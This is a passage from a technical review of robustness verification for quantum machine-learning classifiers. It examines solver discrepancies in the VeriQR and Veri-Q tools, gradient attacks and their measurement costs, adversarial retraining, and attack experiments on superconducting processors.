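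The results are worse in the excitation study. Eight of its inputs have a quick bound of at most 0.0001, but the solver certified all eight as robust at ε = 0.0004, so it overstated their radii by a factor of at least four.

This study also allows a check that does not use the quick bound. Two cluster states whose rotation angles differ by Δ have an infidelity of at most sin²(Δ/2). The classifier labels nearly all training inputs correctly, so it almost certainly gives different labels to the two training inputs nearest the quarter-turn threshold, one on each side. If it does, the label must change at some angle between theirs, and the closer input is at most half the gap from that angle. A gap of 0.08 radians or less therefore guarantees an adversarial example within an infidelity of 0.0004.

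If the 840 training angles are spread over a full turn, the average gap between them is 0.0075 radians. Dividing the rotations equally among the six qubits would raise the average gap for each qubit to 0.045 radians, but there would then be twelve thresholds at which a small enough gap could occur. A robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.0004 is therefore almost certainly wrong, whatever the form of the readout.

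The largest discrepancy is in VeriQR's repository. For the noiseless four-qubit spin-chain model at ε = 0.1, the quick bound fails to certify 558 of the 640 inputs, a robust accuracy of 12.81%, while the exact check finds no adversarial example for any of them, a robust accuracy of 100%. About 87 of these inputs have a quick bound of 0.005 or less, so the solver's result implies radii more than 20 times the value theory gives for a projective readout.

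The clothing model shows a similar pattern. Without noise, 94 of its 1,000 inputs have a quick bound of at most 0.001, but the solver finds adversarial examples for only 44 inputs at ε = 0.005. The solver must therefore have overstated the radius at least fivefold for 50 or more inputs.

The sources do not explain these differences, which affect at least one classifier run with each of the two solvers. The example commands in the documentation of *VeriQRobust*, Veri-Q's Python code for the 2020 paper, run the first three case studies with mixed states and the digits with pure states. According to Guan and colleagues, the mixed-state runs used CVXPY, a convex optimisation package, and the pure-state run used a general-purpose optimiser from SciPy.

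A verifier could catch such errors with little extra computation. For a pure input and a noiseless circuit with a projective readout, the construction given earlier produces the nearest state on the decision boundary. A program could compute the distance to this state and reject any solver answer larger than that distance. For noisy circuits with pure inputs, the eigenvalue certificate from the dual problem would give a reliable lower bound.

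Depolarizing noise just before the readout pulls all two-class probabilities towards 50% but does not move the decision boundary, so the true radius stays the same. In the one-qubit rows, the exact figure stays at 90% with noise, while the quick figure drops by half a percentage point only because the quick bound becomes looser.

Bit flips before a single-qubit readout in the standard basis also do not move the boundary. If the clothing model has such a readout, its exact figure should not depend on the flip probability, but the figure falls from 97.2% to 96.7% as the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The random part of the noise, which the tables do not record, may have differed between the two runs. The repository's two tables for this model also disagree. At a flip probability of 0.01 and ε = 0.001, one gives a quick figure of 89.9% and an exact figure of 97.2%, while the other gives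 88.0% and 97.6%.

Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the quick column is the safer guide to how many inputs are robust. The saved adversarial examples are still useful, because anyone can run a saved state through the simulated circuit and confirm that its label changes. But the file is probably incomplete, which matters for retraining.

### Global results up to 20 qubits

For the global check, Lin and colleagues compared the tensor-network method with a baseline that stores full matrices. They stopped any run that exceeded 7,200 seconds.

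| Circuit | Qubits | Noise | K*, full matrices | Time | K*, tensor network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen chain | 8 | depolarizing, 0.05 | 0.93333 | 0.3 s | 0.93304 | 28 s |
| Card fraud | 9 | bit flip, 0.05 | 0.99024 | 1 s | 0.97683 | 14 s |
| Hydrogen chain | 12 | bit flip, 0.005 | 0.99001 | 169 s | 0.98965 | 77 s |
| Hydrogen chain | 12 | phase flip, 0.075 | 1 | 164 s | 0.99880 | 676 s |
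| "inst" | 16 | depolarizing, 0.0005 | – | timeout | 0.99833 | 34 s |
| "inst" | 16 | bit flip, 0.005 | – | timeout | 0.98009 | 1,053 s |
| Grid optimisation | 20 | phase flip, 0.0005 | – | timeout | 0.99868 | 70 s |
| Grid optimisation | 20 | mixed, 0.05 | – | timeout | 0.89682 | 4,636 s |

The full-matrix baseline is faster up to 10 qubits, often by a wide margin. At 12 qubits, the tensor network is faster in three of the four hydrogen-chain runs. From 16 qubits on, the baseline never finishes. Going from 10 to 12 qubits made it about 40 times slower on the hydrogen chain, and if that growth continued, a 16-qubit run would take about four days. At 20 qubits, a single full matrix would need 17.6 terabytes of memory, and the workstation had 314 gigabytes.

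The tensor network's running time depends heavily on the circuit and the noise. With 20 qubits, it ranges from just over a minute to 77 minutes.

The tensor-network values are also too low. Among the 40 runs that have both tensor-network and full-matrix values for the smaller models Lin and colleagues add in the repository, the tensor-network value is lower in 37 and equal in three. The hydrogen-chain circuit helps to show that the error is in the tensor-network values, because its results with depolarizing noise match the formula 1 − 4p/3 for noise on a single readout qubit. For p = 0.075, the formula gives 0.9. The six-qubit version has a full-matrix value of 0.90000 and a tensor-network value of 0.89892.

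Such an underestimate can let a model pass verification when it should fail, as with the income-prediction model discussed earlier. The table gives no second value for 16 and 20 qubits, so readers can't tell how large the error is in those cases.

None of the published verdicts is wrong for this reason, but only because the thresholds are set where a precise value of K* isn't needed. In all 11 cases that passed in the paper's table, δ is at least as large as ε. Since K* is never above 1, any model would have passed, including an untrained one. In the 25 cases that failed, δ is at most three quarters of ε, and none of the computed values of K* is close to low enough to pass. The same is true of the 12 extra cases in the repository. The runs therefore demonstrate that the tool can compute K* for circuits of this size, but they do not show it settling a case where the precise value matters.

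### The size of circuit that current tools can handle

VeriQR's headline figure of 20 qubits applies only to the global check. The models in the main local experiments have at most eight qubits, which Lin and colleagues give as the tool's limit without its optimisations. Checking whether a particular input's label could change is therefore limited to much smaller circuits than computing K*.

The 20-qubit circuit comes from an optimisation algorithm for grid problems and is not a trained classifier. The hydrogen-chain circuits come from a chemistry calculation. The classifiers in the global table, for income, card fraud and credit risk, have eight or nine qubits. The largest published run of this kind predates VeriQR and appears in the fairness paper, which computed K* for shallow models with 27 qubits.

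Other verifiers do not directly check these results. *The Robustness Verification of Linear Sound Quantum Classifiers* (Su, 2023) describes a separate fast method for a restricted class of classifiers and reports a successful run on a convolutional circuit for handwritten digits. The interval-based verifiers in the previous section deal with changes to classical data and noiseless circuits, so their figures measure something different. The 2026 survey by Guan and Ying repeats the earlier finding that the quick bound is close to the exact radius, but it is not an independent replication because both of them co-authored the 2020 paper and VeriQR.

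The errors in the exact column do not undermine that particular finding. For noiseless circuits with pure inputs and projective readouts, the quick bound is even better than it appears in the tables, because the remaining gap comes from the solver.

### Simulated noise and the noise of a real device

VeriQR's random noise is meant to imitate a quantum processor, but the tool draws the positions and probabilities of the errors at random instead of taking them from measurements of a processor. Each result therefore applies to one arbitrary noisy circuit, and another draw could give a different robust accuracy. Repeating the check over many draws would show how much the result varies, but it would not cover a device whose errors follow a different pattern.

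Slides for a 2025 talk by Ji Guan list gate errors, measurement errors and crosstalk (unwanted interaction between qubits) among the limitations of current hardware. The three standard channels act on each qubit separately, so they do not represent crosstalk. Users can supply their own Kraus operators, but must first work out which operators describe their device.

If the ideal circuit is unitary, its noise can be modeled at the end, because any noisy version is equivalent to the ideal circuit followed by some channel on the whole register. But gates spread errors from one qubit to others, so this channel usually contains correlated errors even if each original error affected only one qubit. Independent flips at the end cannot reproduce these correlated errors, and representing the full channel for n qubits may require up to 4ⁿ Kraus operators, or 65,536 for eight qubits.

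A verification result can fail to hold on a real device that is less noisy than the simulated circuit. Suppose a user checks a two-class classifier at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0095, with depolarizing noise of 0.05 on the readout qubit. K* is 0.933, so the largest output change is 0.0093 and the classifier passes. If an engineer then reduces the noise to 0.01, K* rises to 0.987 and the largest change to 0.0099, which exceeds δ. A global certificate that depends on noise is valid only while the device remains at least that noisy. A certificate for the noiseless circuit remains valid when noise is added, because added noise cannot increase K*.

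Guan and Ying acknowledge that VeriQR runs only in classical simulation. They leave hardware-specific noise, drifting calibration and changes over time to future versions, which they want to run directly on quantum processors. The quick bound is the natural starting point because it needs only outcome probabilities, which can be estimated from runs on a processor without a noise model.

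## Searching for adversarial examples and training on them

An adversarial example proves that an input is vulnerable, whereas failing the quick bound does not. There are two main ways to find one. A verifier's solver computes it from the classifier's full matrices, while a gradient attack searches for it using only how the outputs change. Anyone can check the example by running it through the circuit. Developers can also add adversarial examples to the training data to try to make the classifier more robust.

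### Solver counterexamples and attacks

For a given ε, an exact solver either finds a misclassified state within ε of the input or proves that none exists. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius. Guan and Ying point out that this bound and the quick bound together bracket the radius. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

However, a solver may return a state that no attacker could produce by changing the data. VeriQR searches over mixed states by default, and a mixed state does not encode any image. Even a pure state may be unreachable. For example, a black pixel has an amplitude of zero, but the nearest adversarial state may give it a negative or imaginary amplitude. A gradient attack on classical data changes the pixels or sensor readings directly, so its result is a possible input as long as every value stays within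 its permitted range.

Gradient attacks can also act on quantum states directly. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) describes one that inserts an adjustable channel between the encoding and the classifier. The channel initially leaves the state unchanged, and the attack then uses gradients to adjust the channel's parameters.

### How gradient attacks work

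The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every feature of an input x by the same amount:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL).

Here L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each feature, and sgn keeps only the signs, so each feature moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In this formula, ε limits the change in the data, not the infidelity.

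Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Wendlinger and Tscharke (2024), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning*, a tutorial for the programming library PennyLane, implement it as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current, perturbed image.
3. Move every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss.
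4. Clip the total change to each pixel so that it is at most ε = 0.1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

With these settings, the clipping never has any effect, because ten steps of 0.01 cannot add up to more than 0.1.

On a quantum processor, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from measurements. Making a tiny change to a feature and comparing the outputs works poorly, because random variation between shots hides the small difference. The parameter-shift rule uses large changes instead. If a feature t sets the angle of a standard one-qubit rotation, any outcome probability P varies with t as a sine wave plus a constant, and its derivative is exactly

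dP/dt = ½[P(t + π/2) − P(t − π/2)].

In the one-qubit classifier from the first section, the centre of category a is at t = 1, where the probability of outcome 0 (label a) is 54.4%. The two shifted circuits give outcome 0 with probabilities of 0.2% and 99.8%, so the derivative of this probability with respect to t is about −0.498. Increasing t makes label a less likely, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to t = 1.1, where label b has a probability of 50.6%. The infidelity between the original and perturbed states is 0.0025, slightly above the exact radius of 0.0019.

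Gradient attacks can also miss obvious adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier rotates a qubit from |0⟩ by an angle x, measures it and assigns label 0 if outcome 0 is more likely. At x = 0 the derivative is zero, so FGSM with an exact gradient leaves the input unchanged for any ε, even though x = 2 would change the label. An attacker who estimates the gradient from few shots would probably succeed. The two shifted circuits used for the estimate both give random outcomes, so their estimated difference is unlikely to be exactly zero, and a step of 2 radians in either direction crosses the boundary.

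### The cost in circuit runs

The parameter-shift rule needs two circuits per feature, and each circuit needs many shots. For N_x features and N_s shots per circuit, Guan and Ying calculate that each FGSM example takes 2·N_s·N_x runs. They also describe a masked version, used in hardware experiments, that takes fewer runs and changes only the most influential features.

Computing a gradient takes more circuits if the data are encoded more than once, because each encoding gate needs its own pair of shifted circuits. Wendlinger and Tscharke's classifier encodes each of 256 pixels three times, so one gradient takes 1,536 circuits. Ten rounds of PGD at 1,000 shots per circuit would take about 15 million runs for one image.

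The number of shots per circuit also has to grow with the number of features. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) argue in *When cheap gradients fail* that shot noise adds an error to every component of the gradient. With d features and s shots per feature, the total squared error is proportional to d/s. To keep the attack pointing in roughly the right direction, s must therefore grow in proportion to d, so the total number of shots grows as d². If the permitted length of the perturbation grows as √d, the total grows as d^2.5.

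Li and colleagues simulated attacks on quantum image classifiers with 4 to 10 qubits and 16 to 784 features. The total number of shots needed grew roughly as the cube of the number of features, because gradients became smaller in larger models. For a 784-pixel image, an attack close to full strength needed about 500 million shots, or 15 hours at 100 microseconds per shot. For an ordinary neural network, calculating a gradient took about as much computation as five evaluations of the network, regardless of the number of pixels.

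The 15-hour figure depends heavily on how strong the attack has to be. The paper's comparison with neural networks uses a much looser target, which implies about 5 million shots for the same image size, or eight minutes. Small inputs need even fewer shots. Li and colleagues measured gradients for 100 images with 12 features on an IBM processor and evaluated the resulting attacks on a noiseless simulation. Accuracy under attack was 42.2% with 24 shots per image and 14.0% with 24,576. At the same speed, 24,576 shots would take about 2.5 seconds.

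Li and colleagues also simulated the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that balances the size of the perturbation against its effect on the label. In three of four models, the attack was more effective with moderate shot noise than with exact gradients, by at most 0.9 percentage points, so more shots do not always make an attack stronger. Li and colleagues suggest that the noise helps the search escape poor local solutions.

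Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can simulate the circuit needs no measurements, because they can differentiate the simulation instead. Wendlinger and Tscharke's script, which covers training, attack and retraining, runs in about five minutes on an ordinary processor. The exact solver also needs a simulation, so an attacker with the same model needs little computation to attack any classifier that the solver can verify. The need for many measurements protects only circuits too large to simulate, which the exact solver cannot verify.

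### Attacks on simulated classifiers

Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, simulated attacks on amplitude-encoded classifiers for handwritten digits, images of cold atoms and states of a magnetic chain. Some attacks, including FGSM, PGD and a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, used full knowledge of the model. Others worked without full knowledge, either by estimating gradients from the model's outputs or by reusing adversarial examples made for a substitute model. Changes too small for a person to notice fooled classifiers whose accuracy was nearly state-of-the-art.

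Transfer attacks matter because an attacker can run them without computing gradients on quantum hardware. West and colleagues (2022) found in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* that quantum classifiers resisted attacks designed for classical networks, while attacks designed for quantum classifiers also fooled classical ones. Their datasets included photographs of clothing and faces. They concluded that the quantum models had learned features that the classical networks missed, and proposed comparing the two kinds of model to detect attacks.

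Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) questioned this apparent quantum advantage in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*. They noted that the earlier study had not examined the effects of training time, learning rate or regularisation, and had used only amplitude encoding. Their own dataset had 1,000 training and 200 test images of four simple symbols, such as a plus and a minus sign, so it was easy to see whether an attack had drawn part of another symbol or added what looked like noise.

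They compared four models:

- an 8-qubit circuit with 32 layers that encoded each pixel three times;
- a similar circuit with amplitude encoding;
- a small convolutional network;
- a "Fourier network", a classical model built from sines and cosines, like the output of the re-uploading circuit.

All four models reached nearly perfect accuracy. PGD attacks transferred between the quantum and classical models in both directions. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security*, a summary by two of the same researchers, concludes that the quantum models were not intrinsically more robust than the classical ones. Penalising large encoding weights, as Berberich and colleagues proposed, made the re-uploading circuit more resistant to attacks.

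This study shows that resistance to transferred attacks is not a general property of quantum classifiers. It does not refute the earlier result for photographs, because classifying four simple symbols is much easier than recognising faces. Resistance to a transferred attack is also weak evidence of robustness to a direct one. If two models have different decision boundaries, an attack designed for one may fail to cross the other's boundary even when that boundary lies closer to the input.

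Universal perturbations would also save an attacker money, because one costly calculation would serve many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations for multiple classification tasks with quantum classifiers* (2023) considers perturbations that work across several tasks. Dowling and colleagues found evidence that sufficiently chaotic circuits are protected against universal attacks, which may limit this approach.

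*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) compares attacks on data with changes to the quantum state. On points in two interlocking crescents, FGSM and PGD, which follow the gradient, each lowered accuracy by 4.0%, while random changes to the state's rotation angles lowered it by 1.0%. The paper concludes that attacks on classical data are the greater threat, but it did not test state perturbations that follow the gradient. Every change to the data also changes the encoded state, so the best attack on the state must be at least as strong as the best data attack that moves the state by the same distance.

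### The retraining loop

Adversarial training uses the examples that an attack or a solver finds. With a verifier, the loop has five steps:

1. Check every correctly classified training input at a chosen ε.
2. For each input ρ that fails, save the adversarial state σ.
3. Give σ the correct label of ρ.
4. Add the labelled states to the training data and retrain the classifier.
5. Verify the new classifier, and repeat if necessary.

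The last step is essential because retraining moves the decision boundary. A state that was adversarial may now get the correct label while a nearby state gets the wrong one.

Step 3 assumes that every state within ε of ρ ought to have the same label as ρ. This assumption fails if ε is too large. In the one-qubit task, the centres of the two categories are at t = 1 and t = 1.23. The state halfway between them has an infidelity of 0.0033 from both, so no classifier can be robust at both centres for ε = 0.004, the largest threshold in the 2020 paper by Guan and colleagues. Retraining at that threshold could add nearly identical states with opposite labels to the training set.

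For a noiseless two-class circuit with pure inputs and a projective measurement, the robustness radius depends only on the probability p₁ of the assigned label, so retraining can enlarge the radius of a correctly classified input only by raising p₁ for that input. Ordinary training also tends to raise p₁, so a fair test of adversarial training would compare it with an equal amount of extra training on the original data.

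The PennyLane tutorial happens to include a version of this test. Before retraining, PGD reduced accuracy on the training images to about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. It also changed the classifier's labels for all four images the tutorial displays. Wendlinger and Tscharke then created 20 adversarial images, added them to the 200 originals and trained for two more epochs. Afterwards, the classifier correctly labelled three of the four attacked images, an improvement they attribute to adversarial retraining.

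The tutorial's retraining code never uses the adversarial images, because it draws its batches from positions 0 to 199 of the combined dataset and the adversarial images occupy positions 200 to 219. The classifier had two more epochs of ordinary training, which moved its boundary enough that three old attacks failed. The tutorial does not run a new attack on the retrained model, so its result does not show that the model became more robust. Accuracy on the 50 validation images fell from 98% to 96%, a difference of one image.

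### VeriQR's retraining results

Lin and colleagues write that they applied adversarial training to all the classifiers in their main local experiments and put the results in the code repository. But the retraining table in Veri-Q's documentation has results for only one of them, the 8-qubit clothing classifier. The table marks the iris classifier and the 4-qubit spin-chain classifier as not needing retraining because the exact check had found no adversarial examples.

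For the spin-chain classifier, this is probably a mistake. If its readout is projective, the solver missed hundreds of adversarial examples, as discussed earlier. A faulty solver therefore overstates robustness and fails to supply the examples needed for retraining.

The clothing results include the following rows, with robust accuracy before and after retraining:

| Added noise | ε | Quick | Exact | Time for quick bound |
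|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 90.60% → 90.06% | 97.40% → 98.54% | 0.05 s → 0.05 s |
| none | 0.005 | 81.30% → 93.10% | 95.60% → 97.41% | 0.02 s → 0.03 s |
| bit flip, 0.01 | 0.001 | 88.00% → 85.35% | 97.60% → 98.73% | 19 s → 0.04 s |
| bit flip, 0.01 | 0.005 | 73.70% → 90.01% | 95.90% → 96.73% | 25 s → 0.03 s |
| mixed, 0.01 | 0.001 | 88.00% → 86.04% | 97.60% → 98.83% | 171 s → 0.02 s |
| mixed, 0.01 | 0.005 | 73.70% → 90.11% | 95.90% → 96.64% | 174 s → 0.02 s |

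The exact figure rises in all 12 of the table's comparisons. The quick figure, which is more reliable for this classifier, rises in seven and falls in five. All five falls are at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.005, the quick figure rises by about 12 to 18 percentage points.

The running times suggest a problem with the noisy rows. Before retraining, computing the quick bound took between 18 and 174 seconds for circuits with a named type of noise. Afterwards it took less than 0.04 seconds, about the same as for a noiseless circuit. Lin and colleagues may have left out the noise when they checked the retrained classifiers. If so, part of the apparent improvement may come from removing the noise.

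The dataset also changed. The exact percentages after retraining are consistent with checking the 1,000 original inputs plus the adversarial states found in the first check. For example, in the noiseless run at ε = 0.001, 15 failures among 1,026 inputs give 98.54%. The added states started on or near the decision boundary, so they are more likely than the original inputs to fail after retraining. They could account for most or all of the drops in the quick figure.

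The noiseless run at ε = 0.005 is the best evidence that retraining helped. Its verified robustness under the quick check rose from 81.30% to 93.10%, even though the check now included 44 added states. Because this gain is verified, it does not depend on the choice of attack. But it comes from a single classifier, measured on the data used to train it. Veri-Q's table has no results for new inputs and no control with extra ordinary training.

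The table also doesn't give ordinary accuracy before and after retraining. There may be a hint that accuracy fell, because the quick percentages after retraining imply between 7 and 18 more failures than the counts printed next to them, while the two agree before retraining. Possibly the retrained classifiers mislabelled those inputs, which are included as failures in the percentages.

### Other measures of success

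Lu and colleagues found that adversarial training made their classifiers much more robust to the specific attack used in training. They did not expect the same gain against every attack, and warned that a defence against one kind can leave a classifier open to others. *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022) also tested retraining against the attack that supplied its adversarial training examples, using batches of ten original and ten adversarial samples.

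Accuracy on saved adversarial examples is the weakest of these measures, because the examples target the decision boundary as it was before retraining. Running the same attack again on the retrained model is a better test, and trying a different attack can show whether the model has adapted only to the first one. Verified robust accuracy covers all attacks within ε, but if it is measured on training inputs, it may not hold for new inputs. Guan and Ying use the quick bound to evaluate retraining on a quantum processor, where an exact solver would need a reliable model of the noise.

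Andrews and colleagues trained directly on certified bounds and reported both certified and ordinary accuracy. In the simulation described earlier, ordinary accuracy fell by more than certified accuracy rose.

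## Experiments on superconducting processors

The quick bound needs only outcome probabilities, so it also works on real hardware. In 2022, researchers reported the first attacks on a classifier running on a superconducting chip. A later 20-qubit experiment also computed the quick bound and compared it with the results of an attack.

### The first attacks on a chip

In *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, Ren, Li and colleagues used ten qubits of a 36-qubit chip. One of their classifiers distinguished medical scans of hands from scans of breasts. They encoded each scan's 256 pixels as the angles of rotation gates, which they interleaved with trained gates. After training on the chip, the classifier labelled 97 of 100 test images correctly.

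Ren and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinary computer and then ran the altered images on the chip, which misclassified all 50. An attack designed in simulation can therefore work on a real device, although they note that this requires a high-quality processor.

A second classifier sorted quantum states of a ten-qubit chain into "localized" states, in which the qubits keep their initial pattern, and "thermal" states, in which they lose it. For this task, the attack ran on the chip itself. It rotated each qubit slightly before the chain evolved, using angles calculated from measured gradients. The classifier then mislabelled all ten localized states shown in the paper and five of the ten thermal ones.

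Ren and colleagues judged the altered states to be similar to the originals because each qubit's magnetisation kept its typical pattern. The attack could still turn each qubit by up to one radian, which leaves a fidelity of cos²(0.5), or 0.77, per qubit. For ten qubits, the fidelity could fall to 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.07, which is an infidelity of 0.93. The simulated verification runs used much smaller infidelity thresholds, between 0.0001 and 0.1.

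For adversarial training, the researchers restarted the image classifier from random settings, and after about 25 epochs its accuracy approached 100% on both original and adversarial images. However, the adversarial images targeted the old classifier, and the paper reports no control that restarted training with only the original images. The one example it describes in detail also stays close to the decision boundary after retraining, with a label probability of 59%.

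### The 20-qubit benchmark

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, aimed to bound the robustness radius on hardware, using the quick bound from below and an attack from above. Ji Guan, who helped develop the quick bound, is a coauthor. An exact calculation was infeasible because the semidefinite program for 20 qubits would need matrices with about a million rows.

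The new chip had more qubits than the earlier one but higher error rates:

| | Ren and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits used | 10 of 36 | 20 of 72 |
| Average energy lifetime of a qubit | 150 µs | 19 µs |
| Error per two-qubit gate | 0.7% | 1.9–2.0% |
| Image task | hand or breast scans | letters Q and T |
| Pixels per image | 256 | 169 |
| Trained parameters (image task) | 260 | 181 |
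| Test accuracy (image task) | 97% | 96% |

For the letter task, Zhang and colleagues used 500 training and 100 test images. They shrank each image to 15 × 15 pixels and kept the central 169 pixels. Each pixel value, added to a trained offset, set the angle of one gate. The circuit had 40 layers of gates and ended with a measurement of the central qubit.

The second task was a 20-qubit version of the excitation task from the simulated runs. The processor prepared a cluster state and rotated its qubits by an angle α, and the classifier had to label the state by whether α was more than 90 degrees. All the angles in the dataset were below 67.5 or above 112.5 degrees, so none were near the threshold. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on both training and test states.

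### The masked attack

With the parameter-shift rule, a gradient for all 169 pixels takes 338 circuits, each with many shots. To save runs, Zhang and colleagues developed a masked version of FGSM:

1. Measure the full gradient for 20 test images on the processor.
2. Average the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel.
3. Keep the 15% of pixels with the largest averages, about 25 in all. These carried about 90% of the total gradient.
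4. In every later attack, measure the gradient for these pixels only and change no others.

Computing a masked gradient takes about 50 circuits. The mask also excludes pixels whose gradients are so small that shot noise could reverse their sign. In a simulation with 12 qubits and 100-pixel images, changing the top 25% of pixels was about as effective as changing all of them.

Qubits 7 to 14, in the middle of the chain, had the largest gradients in the cluster task, so the attack shifted the rotation angles of only these eight qubits.

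### A gap of 0.003

Zhang and colleagues picked ten inputs per task, five from each class, and raised the attack strength step by step. At each step they measured the label probability and reconstructed the state of the output qubit by tomography, which combines measurements along several axes. They fitted curves to both sets of results, found the attack strength at which the label probability fell to 50%, and used the infidelity at that point as their upper bound.

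On average, this upper bound exceeded the quick bound by 0.00296 for the letters and 0.00325 for the cluster states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attack is close to optimal and that the quick bound is tight on real hardware. Guan and Ying repeat this conclusion in their survey.

Whether a gap of 0.003 is small depends on the input. For an input with a label probability of 80%, the quick bound is 0.1, so the gap is 3% of the bound. At 55%, the quick bound is 0.0025, which is smaller than the gap.

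The more serious difficulty is that the infidelity describes the output qubit, not the input. The main text introduces both bounds as distances between input states, but the supplement states that all quantities in its derivation refer to the output qubit. Since no channel can increase infidelity, the three distances at the point where the label changes are in this order:

quick bound ≤ output infidelity ≤ input infidelity.

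Only the infidelity between the original and adversarial inputs is an upper bound on the robustness radius. The measured figure may lie below the radius. Guan and Ying's version of the bracket, by contrast, uses the input infidelity, which the experiment did not measure. They also write in their survey that the experiment compared the quick bound with optimal bounds from semidefinite programs, but Zhang and colleagues report no such optimal bounds.

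A one-qubit example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a pure qubit would give its label with probability 90% on a perfect device, but strong depolarizing noise just before the measurement lowers this to 60%. The noise does not move the decision boundary, so the radius is still 0.2. The quick bound, calculated from the noisy probability, is 0.0101. If an attack rotates the input directly to the boundary, the infidelity between the noisy outputs for the original and rotated inputs is 0.0125. This exceeds the quick bound by only 0.0024, a slightly smaller gap than in the experiment, although the true radius is about twenty times the quick bound.

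### Why the output gap is small

Close agreement at the output is expected for a single qubit. If the output qubit is in a pure state and the attack rotates it straight to the decision boundary, its infidelity equals the quick bound.

Mixed states behave similarly. The Bloch vector (x, y, z) lists a qubit's average results for measurements of X, Y and Z, and in this experiment the sign of z determines the label. For any starting state, some state with z = 0 lies exactly at the quick bound, and many others lie only slightly farther away. For example, if the output qubit starts at (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the attack reduces z to zero without changing x, the infidelity is 0.0688, which is 0.0018 above the quick bound of 0.0670.

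If the same attack had also reversed the sign of x, the infidelity would have been 0.32, so the small gap was not inevitable. It shows that the attack moved the output qubit towards the boundary without changing its other two components much, but it doesn't show how much the input had to change.

For the cluster task, the input infidelity is easy to calculate from the attack angles. If the attack changes the rotations of qubits 7 to 14 by δ each, the ideal input states have an infidelity of

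1 − cos¹⁶(δ/2).

The formula is simple because any product of X operators on these eight qubits averages to zero in a cluster state. A shift of 0.1 radians gives an infidelity of 0.02, and a shift of 0.3 radians gives 0.17. Inserting the shift at which each label changed into the formula would turn the existing attack data into upper bounds on the radius. These bounds might be much larger than the quick bound, because separate rotations of eight qubits can reach only a few of the nearby 20-qubit states.

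### The letter task has no input state

In the cluster task, the trained circuit is the same for every input, so the quick bound is a valid guarantee about 20-qubit states. The letter task uses data re-uploading, in which pixels enter the circuit between the trained gates, so there is no encoded input state to which the quick bound could apply. In this task, the bound guarantees only that the label stays the same if the output qubit's state changes by less than the bound.

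The parameter-shift rule instead gives a conservative guarantee about the pixels, which an attacker can change. The derivative of the average Z result with respect to one angle is half the difference between two averages, each between −1 and 1, so its size is at most 1. This also holds on noisy hardware if the noise does not depend on the angle. An image with a label probability of 80% has an average of 0.6 in favour of its label, so it keeps that label if the sizes of the changes to its pixel angles add up to less than 0.6 radians. If an attacker changes only the 25 pixels in the mask, the label is guaranteed if each moves by less than 0.024 radians.

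### Noise and readout correction

Zhang and colleagues argue in their supplement that the quick bound remains valid on noisy hardware, because the inequality behind it holds for mixed states and for any measurement, including a faulty one. This is correct, provided the noise stays the same between runs.

Readout errors, in which the electronics report the wrong outcome, need separate treatment. On average, the electronics read the 20 qubits correctly 95.8% of the time in state 0 and 89.3% in state 1. Zhang and colleagues corrected the measured probabilities with iterative Bayesian unfolding. This method starts by assuming that all outcomes are equally likely, then repeatedly adjusts their probabilities to fit the observed counts, using calibration runs that show how often the device misreads each state. They ran it for at most 50 rounds.

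Their tomography also corrected for readout errors. They explain that both bounds then refer to the same object, the noisy output state followed by a perfect measurement. This is a good reason for the correction, because otherwise readout errors would account for part of the gap between the two bounds.

However, the corrected bound certifies only a classifier that applies the same correction before choosing a label. With the average error rates above, a qubit with a 48% chance of being in state 0 would read as 0 in about 52% of shots, so the corrected and uncorrected classifiers would assign different labels.

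According to the supplement, correction increases the quick bound because readout errors shrink the top label's lead. On this processor, whether correction increases the bound depends on the label. For a qubit with a 70% chance of being in state 1, correction raises the bound from 0.019 to 0.042. For a qubit with a 70% chance of being in state 0, it lowers the bound slightly, from 0.043 to 0.042, because misread 1s had inflated the lead. A system that uses uncorrected counts can calculate a valid bound from them without calibration.

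### Retraining on the processor

Zhang and colleagues generated 200 adversarial examples, 100 per class, with the masked attack and retrained the classifiers on batches that were half original and half adversarial. (Guan and Ying's account differs. It says that the retraining used the adversarial examples of the ten benchmark inputs.) The survey reports how the quick bound changed for the least robust fifth of the samples:

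| | Letters | Cluster states |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy before retraining | 96% | 100% |
| Accuracy on legitimate samples after retraining | 88% | 100% |
| Accuracy on adversarial samples after retraining | 87% | 100% |
| Increase in average quick bound, least robust fifth | 4.22 times | 4.74 times |

Near the boundary, the quick bound grows with the square of the label's lead, so these increases correspond to roughly doubling the lead, for example by raising the label's probability from 55% to 60%. For the letters, accuracy also fell by eight percentage points, so the classifier mislabelled about three times as many legitimate images as before.

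The choice of samples probably exaggerates the gain. Guan and Ying selected the fifth of the samples with the lowest bounds under the original classifier, and any change to the decision boundary tends to move such samples away from it. Suppose the label probabilities are spread evenly between 50% and 90%. The average quick bound is then about 0.002 for the lowest fifth and 0.060 for the whole dataset. If retraining only reshuffled which samples were close to the boundary, the average for the original lowest fifth would rise 28-fold, with no improvement overall. The increases are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001), but this does not rule out a selection effect. Comparing the lowest fifth before retraining with the new lowest fifth afterwards would rule it out.

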